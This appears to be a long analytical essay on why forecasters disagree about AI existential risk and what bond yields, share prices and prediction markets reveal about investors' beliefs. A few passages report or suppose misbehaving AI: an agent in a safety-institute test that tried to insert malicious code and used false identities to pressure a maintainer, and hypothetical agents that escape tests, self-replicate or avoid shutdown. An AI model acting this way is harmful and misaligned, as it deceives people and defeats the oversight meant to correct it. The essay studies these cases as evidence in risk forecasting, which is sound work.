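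Even a common prior does not guarantee agreement. Lederman argues in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof also assumes that the two people commonly know which prior they share and that each updates on it correctly. This matters for AI risk, where many disputes are about how to reason. An AI researcher may think superforecasters rely too much on history, while they think she trusts long theoretical arguments too much. Each then has little reason to treat the other's estimate as evidence.

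### The adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration between 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought them together in April and May 2023. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well.

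Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, in which each person had to summarize the other's view. They also searched for "cruxes", questions that events would mostly settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run risk. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on four.

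The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that would keep the world's population below 1 million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Concerned group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
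| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

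The gap narrowed slightly, partly for reasons that had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six cited policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention. By the end, the highest skeptical estimate was 2 percent and the lowest concerned estimate was 2.4 percent, so the groups' estimates still did not overlap.

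In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main problem. Both groups expected AI to surpass humans at most economically useful thinking this century, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The skeptics thought some important tasks would still need people, that AI would be slow to gain physical abilities, and that killing everyone would be very hard. The concerned group thought that nobody knew how to give advanced AI safe goals, and that competition would make developers careless.

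Skeptics argued that extinction by 2100 would require a long series of failures, while concerned participants argued that survival would require a long series of successes. As a hypothetical example, if extinction requires five independent events, each with a 50 percent chance, its probability is about 3 percent. If survival requires five such events instead, the probability of extinction is about 97 percent. The two estimates differ only in which outcome is taken as the default.

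These defaults came from different views of history. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this difference in trust may not reflect a general difference in how the two groups think, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen.

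The study was small, and its organizers chose participants because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common such disagreements are. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved members of the concerned group. It is also not unusual for opponents to keep their main beliefs after a collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists in which about 34 percent said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers.

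### Learning from years without a disaster

Shared experience might bring people's estimates closer together if argument does not. So far, everyone has seen several years of advanced AI without a catastrophe. A simple model shows how much two people with different priors should learn from this.

Statisticians often use a beta distribution to describe a belief about an unknown probability, which here is the chance of a catastrophe in any one year. A person whose belief is Beta(a, b) estimates that chance at a/(a + b), the mean of the distribution. After n years without a catastrophe, the belief becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the estimate falls to a/(a + b + n). Suppose a pessimist starts with Beta(1, 9), which gives 10 percent a year, and an optimist with Beta(1, 999), which gives 0.1 percent.

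| Years without a catastrophe | Pessimist's estimate | Optimist's estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 3 | 7.7% | 0.0997% | 77 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.099% | about 50 |
| 100 | 0.91% | 0.091% | 10 |

After three years without a catastrophe, the pessimist's estimate is still 77 times the optimist's, though both have updated correctly. Their estimates would come within a factor of ten only after a century without one.

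The optimist would also react weakly to bad news. The Beta(1, 999) prior carries about as much weight as a thousand years of data, so a catastrophe in the fourth year would only double the estimate, to 0.2 percent. Someone else might start at 0.2 percent by giving a 99 percent chance that the annual risk is 0.1 percent and a 1 percent chance that it is 10 percent. One catastrophe would raise this person's estimate to about 5 percent. Two people can thus give nearly the same estimate but differ greatly in how easily they would change it, and most surveys of AI risk record only the estimate.

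Real people may learn from quiet periods less carefully than the model assumes. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev gave 100 people six choices between simple gambles. Half read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half learned by pressing buttons on a screen. Each press showed one outcome, and they could press as often as they liked before making a choice that counted.

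In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Only 36 percent of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned from experience. The second group behaved as if the rare loss was less likely to matter than its probability implied. They also neglected rare gains, so optimism alone does not explain their choices. When the choice was between a certain gain of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of winning 32, 48 percent of those who read the description gambled, but only 20 percent of those who learned from experience did.

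Much of the effect came from small samples. People typically pressed the buttons about 15 times, or seven or eight times per option. Someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10 percent of the time. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) reviewed more than 70,000 such choices and found that small samples were the largest cause, but that some of the effect remained even when people had seen representative outcomes.

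A developer that has released many models without a disaster is in a similar position to the people pressing buttons, and might come to give the risk too little weight. The comparison is loose, because the gambles had small stakes and fixed probabilities, whereas AI systems keep becoming more capable. Developers and investors can also read descriptions of the danger, and people who choose from descriptions often give rare events too much weight. These experiments could therefore help explain why some people who mainly read about AI catastrophe would overestimate the risk.

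### Near misses and test results

Near misses and worrying test results are more common than catastrophes, so they could teach people faster. How much someone should learn from one depends on how much likelier they think it is in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

new odds of catastrophe = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

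Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 20 percent, and a skeptic puts it at 0.12 percent. An AI agent then escapes from a test environment, and both agree that such an escape is four times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. The concerned forecaster should move to 50 percent and the skeptic to about 0.5 percent. They are still far apart, but after six independent results of this kind they would be at 99.9 percent and 83 percent. If the skeptic instead thinks escapes are equally likely either way, no number of escapes will change the skeptic's estimate.

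*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes a test that people could easily interpret in different ways. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. A worried reader will notice the deception, while a skeptical one will notice that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, that the test ran without the developers' cyber safeguards, and that an ordinary human check worked.

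Participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed in this way about several possible events. One was a year of world economic growth above 15 percent before 2070, which divided people within both groups. Ten of the 22 said it would raise their estimate of existential risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others saw it as evidence that dangerous AI was coming.

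The concerned group's answers about a series of increasingly deadly AI accidents depended on how the researchers asked the question. In the quick forecasts, the median estimate of existential risk was 37 percent if the accidents happened by 2030 and 23 percent if they did not. In the longer exercise, it was 17 percent if they happened and again 23 percent if they did not. People who thought about it for longer may have given more weight to how governments would respond. The group had only 11 people, though, so a few different answers could reverse the result.

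The best crux was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median skeptic gave this a 1 percent chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent. A positive finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. Concerned participants were divided over how to interpret such a finding, because it would suggest that dangerous AI was close but also that testers could detect it in time. Without such a finding, their median estimate of existential catastrophe would fall from 25 to about 23 percent.

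Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, the answer to this question would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average. This is partly because a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A skeptic at 0.1 percent can therefore see at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 1 percent, since 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. People with very low estimates have to expect that most new evidence will hardly change those estimates.

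Participants were also selective about whose opinion counted as evidence. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 6 percent. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their estimates at all, and one of them said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The skeptics would respond much more if superforecasters changed their minds. Aumann thought this kind of distrust in other people's reasoning might explain disagreement. The gap between the groups would narrow if the researchers halved their estimates, but both groups thought this unlikely. If it did not happen, the median concerned estimate would rise to about 32 percent while the median skeptic's stayed at 0.1 percent. Learning the outcome would therefore widen the gap between a typical pair of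 opponents by about 10 percent on average.

### Scenarios that nobody has imagined

The events discussed so far are ones that people can describe. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the main difficulty with frontier AI is that nobody has yet thought of many of the possible harms. They contrast this with medicine, where a regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs, and only needs to find out how often the drug causes it.

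Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. People tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem. Suppose two analysts read the same AI incident reports. One considers only past events, finds no catastrophes in the record, and may put the expected loss at zero. The other might add a single imagined scenario with a 0.1 percent annual chance and $10 trillion in damage, which gives an expected loss of $10 billion a year.

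Carpenter and colleagues propose a process they call dark speculation. One team writes detailed scenarios of catastrophe, and insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats. Insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A US government program has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium across part of Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner and the wind direction.

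In their mathematical model, this process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on past events alone. It could also restrain exaggerated fears, because underwriters would have to put a number on each scenario. But the model assumes that underwriters can judge these scenarios reasonably well, and for AI catastrophes they have no past claims to learn from. Detailed scenarios can also mislead, because people often find a scenario more believable as it gains detail, although each added detail makes it less probable. However many scenarios the team writes, analysts still have to decide how much probability to leave for the ones it has missed. No data can determine that amount, so analysts can reasonably choose very different ones.

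When people know this little, a small change in a question can change their answer a lot. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others. If asked how confident they are that a star will come up, one person might answer 1/6, because only one face definitely has a star. If asked whether a star could come up, another might answer 4/6, counting the three uncertain faces as well, even though both have the same information about the die. Similarly, one forecaster may report only the AI risk that the evidence clearly supports, while another also includes the risk that the evidence cannot rule out.

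### When people cannot interpret AI systems

People can disagree about probabilities and still understand each other. Brunnermeier gives the example of two traders who expect different interest rates but mean the same thing by a rate rise and agree on what might cause one. He calls this shared understanding, which becomes common understanding if it is also common knowledge. The participants in the adversarial collaboration seem to have mostly had shared understanding, since they could explain each other's arguments.

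Brunnermeier is mainly concerned about what he calls asymmetric understanding, in which one party can anticipate another's actions but the other systematically misreads the first. He thinks this could happen between AI agents and people, because AI agents learn from vast amounts of human writing, while people often cannot translate an agent's decision rule into concepts they know. His example is a move by the AI program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

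Asymmetric understanding could make disagreements between human skeptics and pessimists harder to settle. If nobody can tell why a model behaved well in a test, one person may conclude that it is safe and another that it recognized the test. But asymmetric understanding doesn't explain why the two groups disagree in the first place, since neither understands AI systems in a way that the other can't. The gap in understanding also might not last, since experts came to understand AlphaGo's move after studying it.

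Market prices could also become less informative if AI agents do much of the trading. Investors can learn from a price only if they have some idea of how other traders' information affects it, and Brunnermeier argues that they may lose that understanding. He presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and he expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the dangers.

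## What bond yields and share prices say about AI risk

Even if argument and experience leave forecasters far apart, market prices might show what the investors with most of the money believe. Economists have studied beliefs about AI mainly through the prices of long-term government bonds. A bond that repays in 30 years is worth less today if its buyers expect to be either very rich or dead by then. Bond prices suggest that investors do not widely expect AI to cause either outcome soon, but they reveal little about the smaller probabilities over which forecasters disagree.

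### Why AI should raise long-term interest rates

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until repayment, so the yield rises when the price falls. The real interest rate is the return on lending after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly changes living standards or human survival.

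Their argument starts with a household that can lend a dollar for a year. It gives up a dollar of consumption now and gets back 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate, provided it is still alive. Economists measure the value of one more dollar by marginal utility, u′(C), which falls as consumption C rises. If lending is too good a deal, households lend more and the rate falls. If it is too poor a deal, they lend less and the rate rises. The rate settles where the cost of lending equals the expected benefit:

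u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × (1 − p) × E[u′(C₁)]

Here C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Impatience, ρ, is the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later, and p is the annual chance, or hazard rate, of human extinction. Chow and colleagues include p in ρ, but separating them makes the effect of extinction risk easier to see.

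Economists commonly assume that u′(C) = C^(−γ), where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. If γ is 2, doubling it cuts the value to a quarter. Suppose also that consumption growth, measured in logarithms, follows a bell curve with mean g and standard deviation σ. With continuous compounding and a small p, taking logarithms of both sides gives

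r = ρ + p + γg − ½γ²σ²

The last term accounts for people saving more when the future is uncertain. An extra dollar is worth more to them if they turn out poor than rich, so a safe bond becomes more attractive and its yield falls. If γ is 2 and σ is 10 percentage points, this term lowers the interest rate by 2 percentage points.

Suppose that ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, and people are certain about growth. With 2 percent growth and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3 percent. Explosive growth, which Chow and colleagues define as at least 30 percent a year, would raise the rate to at least 31 percent. If growth stays at 2 percent but the chance of extinction is 10 percent a year, the rate is about 13 percent. Under certainty, a long bond's yield is roughly the average of the annual rates over its life. If everyone knew that 30 percent growth would begin in 15 years, a 30-year bond would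 yield about 17 percent today.

The evidence for the growth part of the formula is fairly good. Chow and colleagues studied inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada and found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap and the four economies move together, so the data contain fewer independent observations than data points. They also compared interest rates with professional growth forecasts from surveys covering 89 countries.

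Nobody has comparable data for extinction risk, so in an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish relied on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies suggest that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they do not show that bond markets respond to a threat to everyone.

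### Two readings of low yields

Actual yields were far below these levels when Chow and colleagues wrote their post. The 30-year real yield in the United States was below zero in March 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 percent. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4 percent in autumn 2021.

The post gives two possible explanations. One is that markets are efficient and investors have correctly judged transformative AI to be unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years. The other is that investors expect it much later than it will arrive. In that case, anyone who knows better could borrow cheaply or bet that interest rates will rise, and the post estimates that traders could make at least $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. However, a trader who is right about AI may still be unable to profit from such a bet. Chow and colleagues considered market efficiency a reasonable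 starting assumption but presented their argument as only one of several ways to forecast AI.

Yields have risen since then but have not come close to the explosive-growth figures. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that long-term Treasury yields averaged about 4.25 percent in 2023 and 2024, before subtracting inflation. In an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*).

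The strength of low yields as evidence depends on how confident investors would have to be of rapid growth or extinction before yields rose noticeably. The table applies the formula's assumptions to a 10-year bond, again with ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and normal growth of 2 percent. In the middle column, growth may jump to 30 percent after five years. In the last column, humanity may go extinct before the bond repays.

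| Chance of the event | 10-year real yield if the event is explosive growth | 10-year real yield if the event is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 17% | Nobody would lend |

A 50 percent chance of explosive growth has far less than half the effect on bond yields that certainty would have. Buyers value a bond mainly for the futures in which they will need the money, so futures with explosive growth contribute little to its price.

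The 10-year real yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent, well below the 3 percent that the formula gives with no transformative AI. That error of 1.4 percentage points is larger than the effect of a 10 percent chance of either explosive growth or extinction. A different γ would also change the prediction. Chow and colleagues report that economists usually use values equivalent to a γ between 0.5 and 5, so 2 percent growth could add from 1 to 10 percentage points to the interest rate. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors do not think explosive growth or extinction is more likely than not within a decade, but poor evidence about whether they give either event a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance.

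Faster economic growth might also fail to raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept one version of this point. If growth keeps bringing new products that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they become, and faster growth would not raise rates. The same would be true if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's. Neither exception applies to extinction risk, which should still raise rates.

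The risk of a disaster that people would survive lowers real interest rates, whereas extinction risk raises them. If γ is 2 and there is a 1 percent chance each year that an AI-caused disaster will halve everyone's consumption, an extra dollar would be worth four times as much after the disaster. People would therefore pay more for safe bonds, and the real rate would fall by about 3 percentage points, assuming the government would still repay its debts. A 1 percent annual chance of extinction would raise the rate by only 1 point. If investors feared both, yields could stay low or fall further.

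### Yields around the release of new models

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, including aging populations, government borrowing and central banks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) partly avoids this problem by studying how yields change when news about AI arrives. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

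Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by more than 0.10 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Information may have leaked, since outside testers had access to some models before the public did.

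Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to gauge what investors might have learned from the releases. For 17 of them, the median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of the release, which they counted as good news about AI progress. For the other 13, it moved later. Yields fell mainly around the good-news releases and showed no statistically significant change around the others.

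Yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, so these falls could be coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi checked this with a permutation test. They replaced the release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and measured how yields moved around those days. Repeating this 5,000 times showed how large a fall chance alone tends to produce. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no connection with yields. For example, if about 100 of the 5,000 random sets (2%) had shown a larger fall than the real releases, the p-value would have been about 0.04, because the 2% is doubled to allow for rises as well as falls.

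This test assumes that developers were equally likely to release their models on any day of the same year. But one company's release may lead rivals to release theirs sooner, which would make release dates cluster. A second test therefore kept the real release dates and shifted the entire yield history forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. It makes no assumption about how companies choose dates, but it leaves out releases after early July 2025 because it requires yield data from later dates.

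The p-values in the table are corrected for testing many bonds at once. Each window runs from 15 or 30 trading days before a release to the same number of days after it.

| Releases and test | 15-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All releases, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good-news releases, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Good-news releases, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
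| Other releases, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |

By the usual standard of 0.05, the evidence is fairly strong for good-news releases in the shorter window and weaker elsewhere. The longer windows also overlap heavily, especially in 2025, when there were 16 release dates. No single event explains the pattern, because leaving out any one date made little difference to the size of the falls, even the date of GPT-4's release, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The results for good-news releases also held up at long maturities when Andrews and Farboodi drew their random dates only from days with other important events, such as Federal Reserve meetings or Treasury auctions.

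### What the falls would mean in the simple model

Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the formula above to infer investors' beliefs from the falls. They looked at inflation-linked bonds and at interest rates for periods starting ten years ahead, by which time any lasting effect of AI might have begun. These rates fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release, compared with other dates. The part of the movement that would reflect uncertainty about growth was negligible, which leaves p and γg to explain the fall.

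If γ is 2 and only expected growth changed, expected growth must have fallen by half of 0.098, or 0.049 percentage points a year. If only p changed, the annual probability of an extreme outcome must have fallen by 0.098 percentage points. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and an economy so abundant that financial assets no longer matter, because bonds would be worthless in either case.

Over 30 releases, these changes add up to a drop of 1.47 percentage points in annual growth, or of 2.93 points in the annual probability of extinction or unlimited abundance. The second figure is hard to believe because a probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to start with an annual probability of at least 2.93 percent. That amounts to a 77 percent chance over 50 years. Few people except the most committed optimists and pessimists about AI believed that in 2022. Andrews and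 Farboodi call the magnitudes surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible.

They also tested whether a change in the chance of extreme outcomes could explain all of the movement in bond prices. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that repay on the same day would both be worthless after extinction. If investors changed only their estimate of the chance of extreme outcomes, both prices would move by the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged. The ratio changed for maturities of about nine years or more, which suggests that beliefs about something else, perhaps inflation, changed as well.

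### Open models had the opposite effect

The 30 releases come from companies that keep their flagship models closed, so outsiders can use them but not download them. Björkegren repeated an earlier version of the study with 47 models from late 2022 to August 2025, adding models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, among others. Of the 47, 24 were closed and 23 had open weights, which means anyone can download, modify and run them.

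| Releases | Change in 30-year Treasury yield by 15 trading days after release | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Down 0.13 to 0.18 points | 0.01 or below |
| Open models | Up 0.11 to 0.15 points | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| All models together | Not distinguishable from zero | |

Björkegren ran his own permutation tests and found the difference between open and closed models more reliable than the rise around open models alone. When he used the median change instead of the average, most of that rise was within the range that random dates produced. Andrews and Farboodi later added 14 release dates from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample. The falls around good-news releases remained but had less statistical support.

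Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts of general AI moved in much the same way around releases of both. A theory in which yields simply follow expected AI progress therefore cannot explain why yields moved in opposite directions. Björkegren also checked how capable the models were, how far they were behind the best available model, and whether a Chinese company had made them, but none of these explained the difference.

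One possible explanation is that investors consider open models more dangerous because users can remove their safeguards. By the formula, a higher chance of extinction would raise yields. But open models may also lead more companies to borrow and invest in AI, which would raise yields even if beliefs about danger stayed the same. Björkegren does not choose between these explanations, and he warns that the two kinds of release may have coincided with different market conditions.

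### Why good news about AI could lower yields

Several economists have proposed reasons bond yields could fall even as investors become more optimistic about growth. Most drop the assumption that everyone shares in that growth.

The economist Caleb Maresca has modeled AI both raising and lowering interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that AI will take over human work and that households will control the new AI labor in proportion to their wealth. People then race to build up wealth before the AI arrives, which drives interest rates up. In his 2026 paper, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the risk-free rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, according to Blockworks' financial newsletter. As Andrews and Farboodi describe it, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving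 sets the price of safe bonds may become poorer.

The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, and bondholders expect their own consumption to fall by 1 percent a year because AI will take their jobs. They would be willing to lend at 0 percent, however fast the rest of the economy was growing.

Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that prices depend most on wealthy investors, who would want to spend some of their future riches now, and that growth of 30 percent a year could not happen without benefits throughout the economy. Their argument is stronger for growth that fast than for Maresca's 11 percent. It also assumes that rich people would spend or borrow more as their prospects improved. The economist Ricardo Caballero has modeled the opposite case, in which AI makes wealthy households richer, they save most of the gains, and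 the extra saving lowers interest rates.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer an explanation based more on government debt. If AI makes the economy grow faster, the US government will collect more tax and be able to repay its debts more easily. Investors would then accept a lower yield on Treasury bonds because the bonds would be safer.

Andrews and Farboodi found little support in other markets for the idea that US debt had become safer. If it had, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, but the price mostly moved no more than it did on random dates. The gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened, since AI would not necessarily make companies safer, but it did not widen around good-news releases. Neither result is decisive. For example, AI may have made investors less worried about companies and the government at the same time,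 which would leave the gap unchanged.

None of these theories explains why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news may not have been very bad. They looked at another Metaculus question, on whether human-level AI would exist before 2040. The probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the bad-news ones. Forecasters may therefore have learned something encouraging about AI progress from both.

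Large technology companies' spending plans suggest more optimism about growth than bond yields do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasters expected them to spend about twice as much in 2026. These companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the study infers both high expected growth and great uncertainty, which have opposite effects on interest rates. If γ is 2, expecting one more percentage point of growth raises the rate by 2 points, and a standard deviation of 10 points in growth lowers it by 2 points. Bond investors could therefore expect an AI boom without yields changing.

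### Why share prices are harder to interpret

Share prices may also reflect beliefs about AI, since they can react quickly to news that affects profits. Nvidia's shares, for example, fell sharply on January 27, 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. But Andrews and Farboodi found that neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, moved much differently around the 30 releases they studied than around random dates.

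Part of the difficulty is that faster growth affects share prices by raising both future dividends and the interest rate, r, at which investors discount them. If dividends grow forever at rate g, a share is worth its annual dividend divided by (r − g). Suppose ρ is 3 percent and the whole economy's growth rate rises permanently from 2 to 4 percent.

| Value of γ | Share price at 2% growth | Share price at 4% growth |
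|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 times the dividend | 100 times the dividend |
| 1 | 33 times the dividend | 33 times the dividend |
| 2 | 20 times the dividend | 14 times the dividend |

The same good news about growth doubles the share price in one case, leaves it unchanged in another and cuts it by more than a quarter in the third. A higher chance of extinction lowers the price in all three cases, but higher interest rates or lower expected profits could just as well cause a fall in share prices.

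Another complication is that AI shares have insurance value in *Hedging the Singularity*. Suppose a worker earns $100 a year and has a 10 percent chance of losing half of it to AI. Shares in an AI company would pay $300 if that happened and $100 if it did not, for an average of $120. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to the worker after the loss. Ignoring discounting, the shares are then worth 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 × 2, or $150, and the $30 above the average payout is their insurance value.

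Now suppose the same AI also kills everyone half the time. Money is worthless in that case, so the value of the shares falls to $120. A rise in AI share prices could therefore mean that investors expect larger profits or are more afraid of losing their jobs. A fall could mean they are less afraid of losing their jobs or more afraid of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi point out that fear of a survivable disaster could also explain falling bond yields, since investors would pay more for safe bonds as well as AI shares.

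Shen tried to separate the different risks by matching the topics of newspaper articles with seven kinds of harm in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of AI risks. Four of the seven produced usable daily measures: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social, economic and environmental harm. Only misinformation news had a reliable effect. The study had no usable daily measure for AI system safety and failures, the category closest to loss of control.

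Shares more sensitive to misinformation news earned about half a percent a month more than less sensitive shares, after adjusting for standard risk factors. But the misinformation measure peaked mainly around news of laws and policy, including the passage of the EU's AI Act and US executive orders. Shen concludes that AI policy became clearer at these peaks, and that investors wanted a higher return on shares that would do badly if it became uncertain again. The extra return therefore seems to compensate investors for political uncertainty. Shen had no measure of system safety, so the study could not test whether shareholders price the failures that worry AI safety researchers most.

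### How small a risk could a bond yield reveal?

The differences between forecasters' estimates are too small to detect in bond yields. The table uses estimates of AI-caused extinction or existential catastrophe by 2100 from the forecasting studies described earlier, each spread evenly over about 77 years. It counts existential catastrophe as extinction, which somewhat overstates the effect on yields.

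| Group | Estimate by 2100 | Increase in real yields if investors agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% | 0.005 points |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% | 0.04 points |
| Concerned group in the 2023 collaboration | 20% | 0.29 points |

If every investor switched from the superforecasters' view to the experts', yields would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points. Even the concerned group's estimate would add only 0.29 points. By comparison, the 30-year US real yield rose by more than 1.6 points between March and December 2022. The effects of these estimates are too small to detect in the level of yields, so low yields do not show that investors reject even a 20 percent risk this century.

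Yields could be much more informative about large risks expected soon. If investors came to see a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years, the 10-year yield in the earlier example would rise from 3 to about 4.1 percent. But a 13 percent chance of explosive growth would have the same effect, so the yield alone would not show whether investors feared extinction or hoped for growth. Share prices might help distinguish the two, because extinction risk lowers them, but faster growth can also lower them if γ is above 1.

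## Why investors who see the risk may be unable to trade on it

Market prices reflect investors' knowledge only if someone can profit by trading on it. An investor who rightly expects an AI catastrophe may have no profitable trade, because the catastrophe would make the winnings worthless or because the position costs too much to hold until other investors agree.

### Contracts that pay after extinction

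A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a No contract pays $1 if it does not. One of the two always pays, so their prices add up to about $1, and people usually read the price of Yes as a probability.

The price of a contract on human extinction does not show how likely traders think extinction is. Suppose traders can buy Yes or No shares in a contract on whether humanity will go extinct within a year. A Yes share pays only if nobody is alive to collect, so it is worthless even to someone who is certain of extinction. A No share pays $1 in every future in which its holder survives, and so does a government bond that repays $1 in a year. If that bond yields 4 percent, it costs about 96 cents, and no sensible trader will pay more than that for a No share. This limit is the same whether the trader puts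 the chance of extinction at zero or at 50 percent, because extinction would make the bond and the share equally worthless.

A trade therefore needs someone willing to pay at least 4 cents for Yes. Otherwise, nobody trades and the quoted price stays near zero. If some people buy Yes for fun or to resell it, the price will be about 4 cents, or about 18 cents for a five-year contract at the same interest rate. None of these prices depends on how likely extinction is. *Don't interpret prediction market prices as probabilities* argues that even for ordinary events, the price depends on what else traders could earn with their money.

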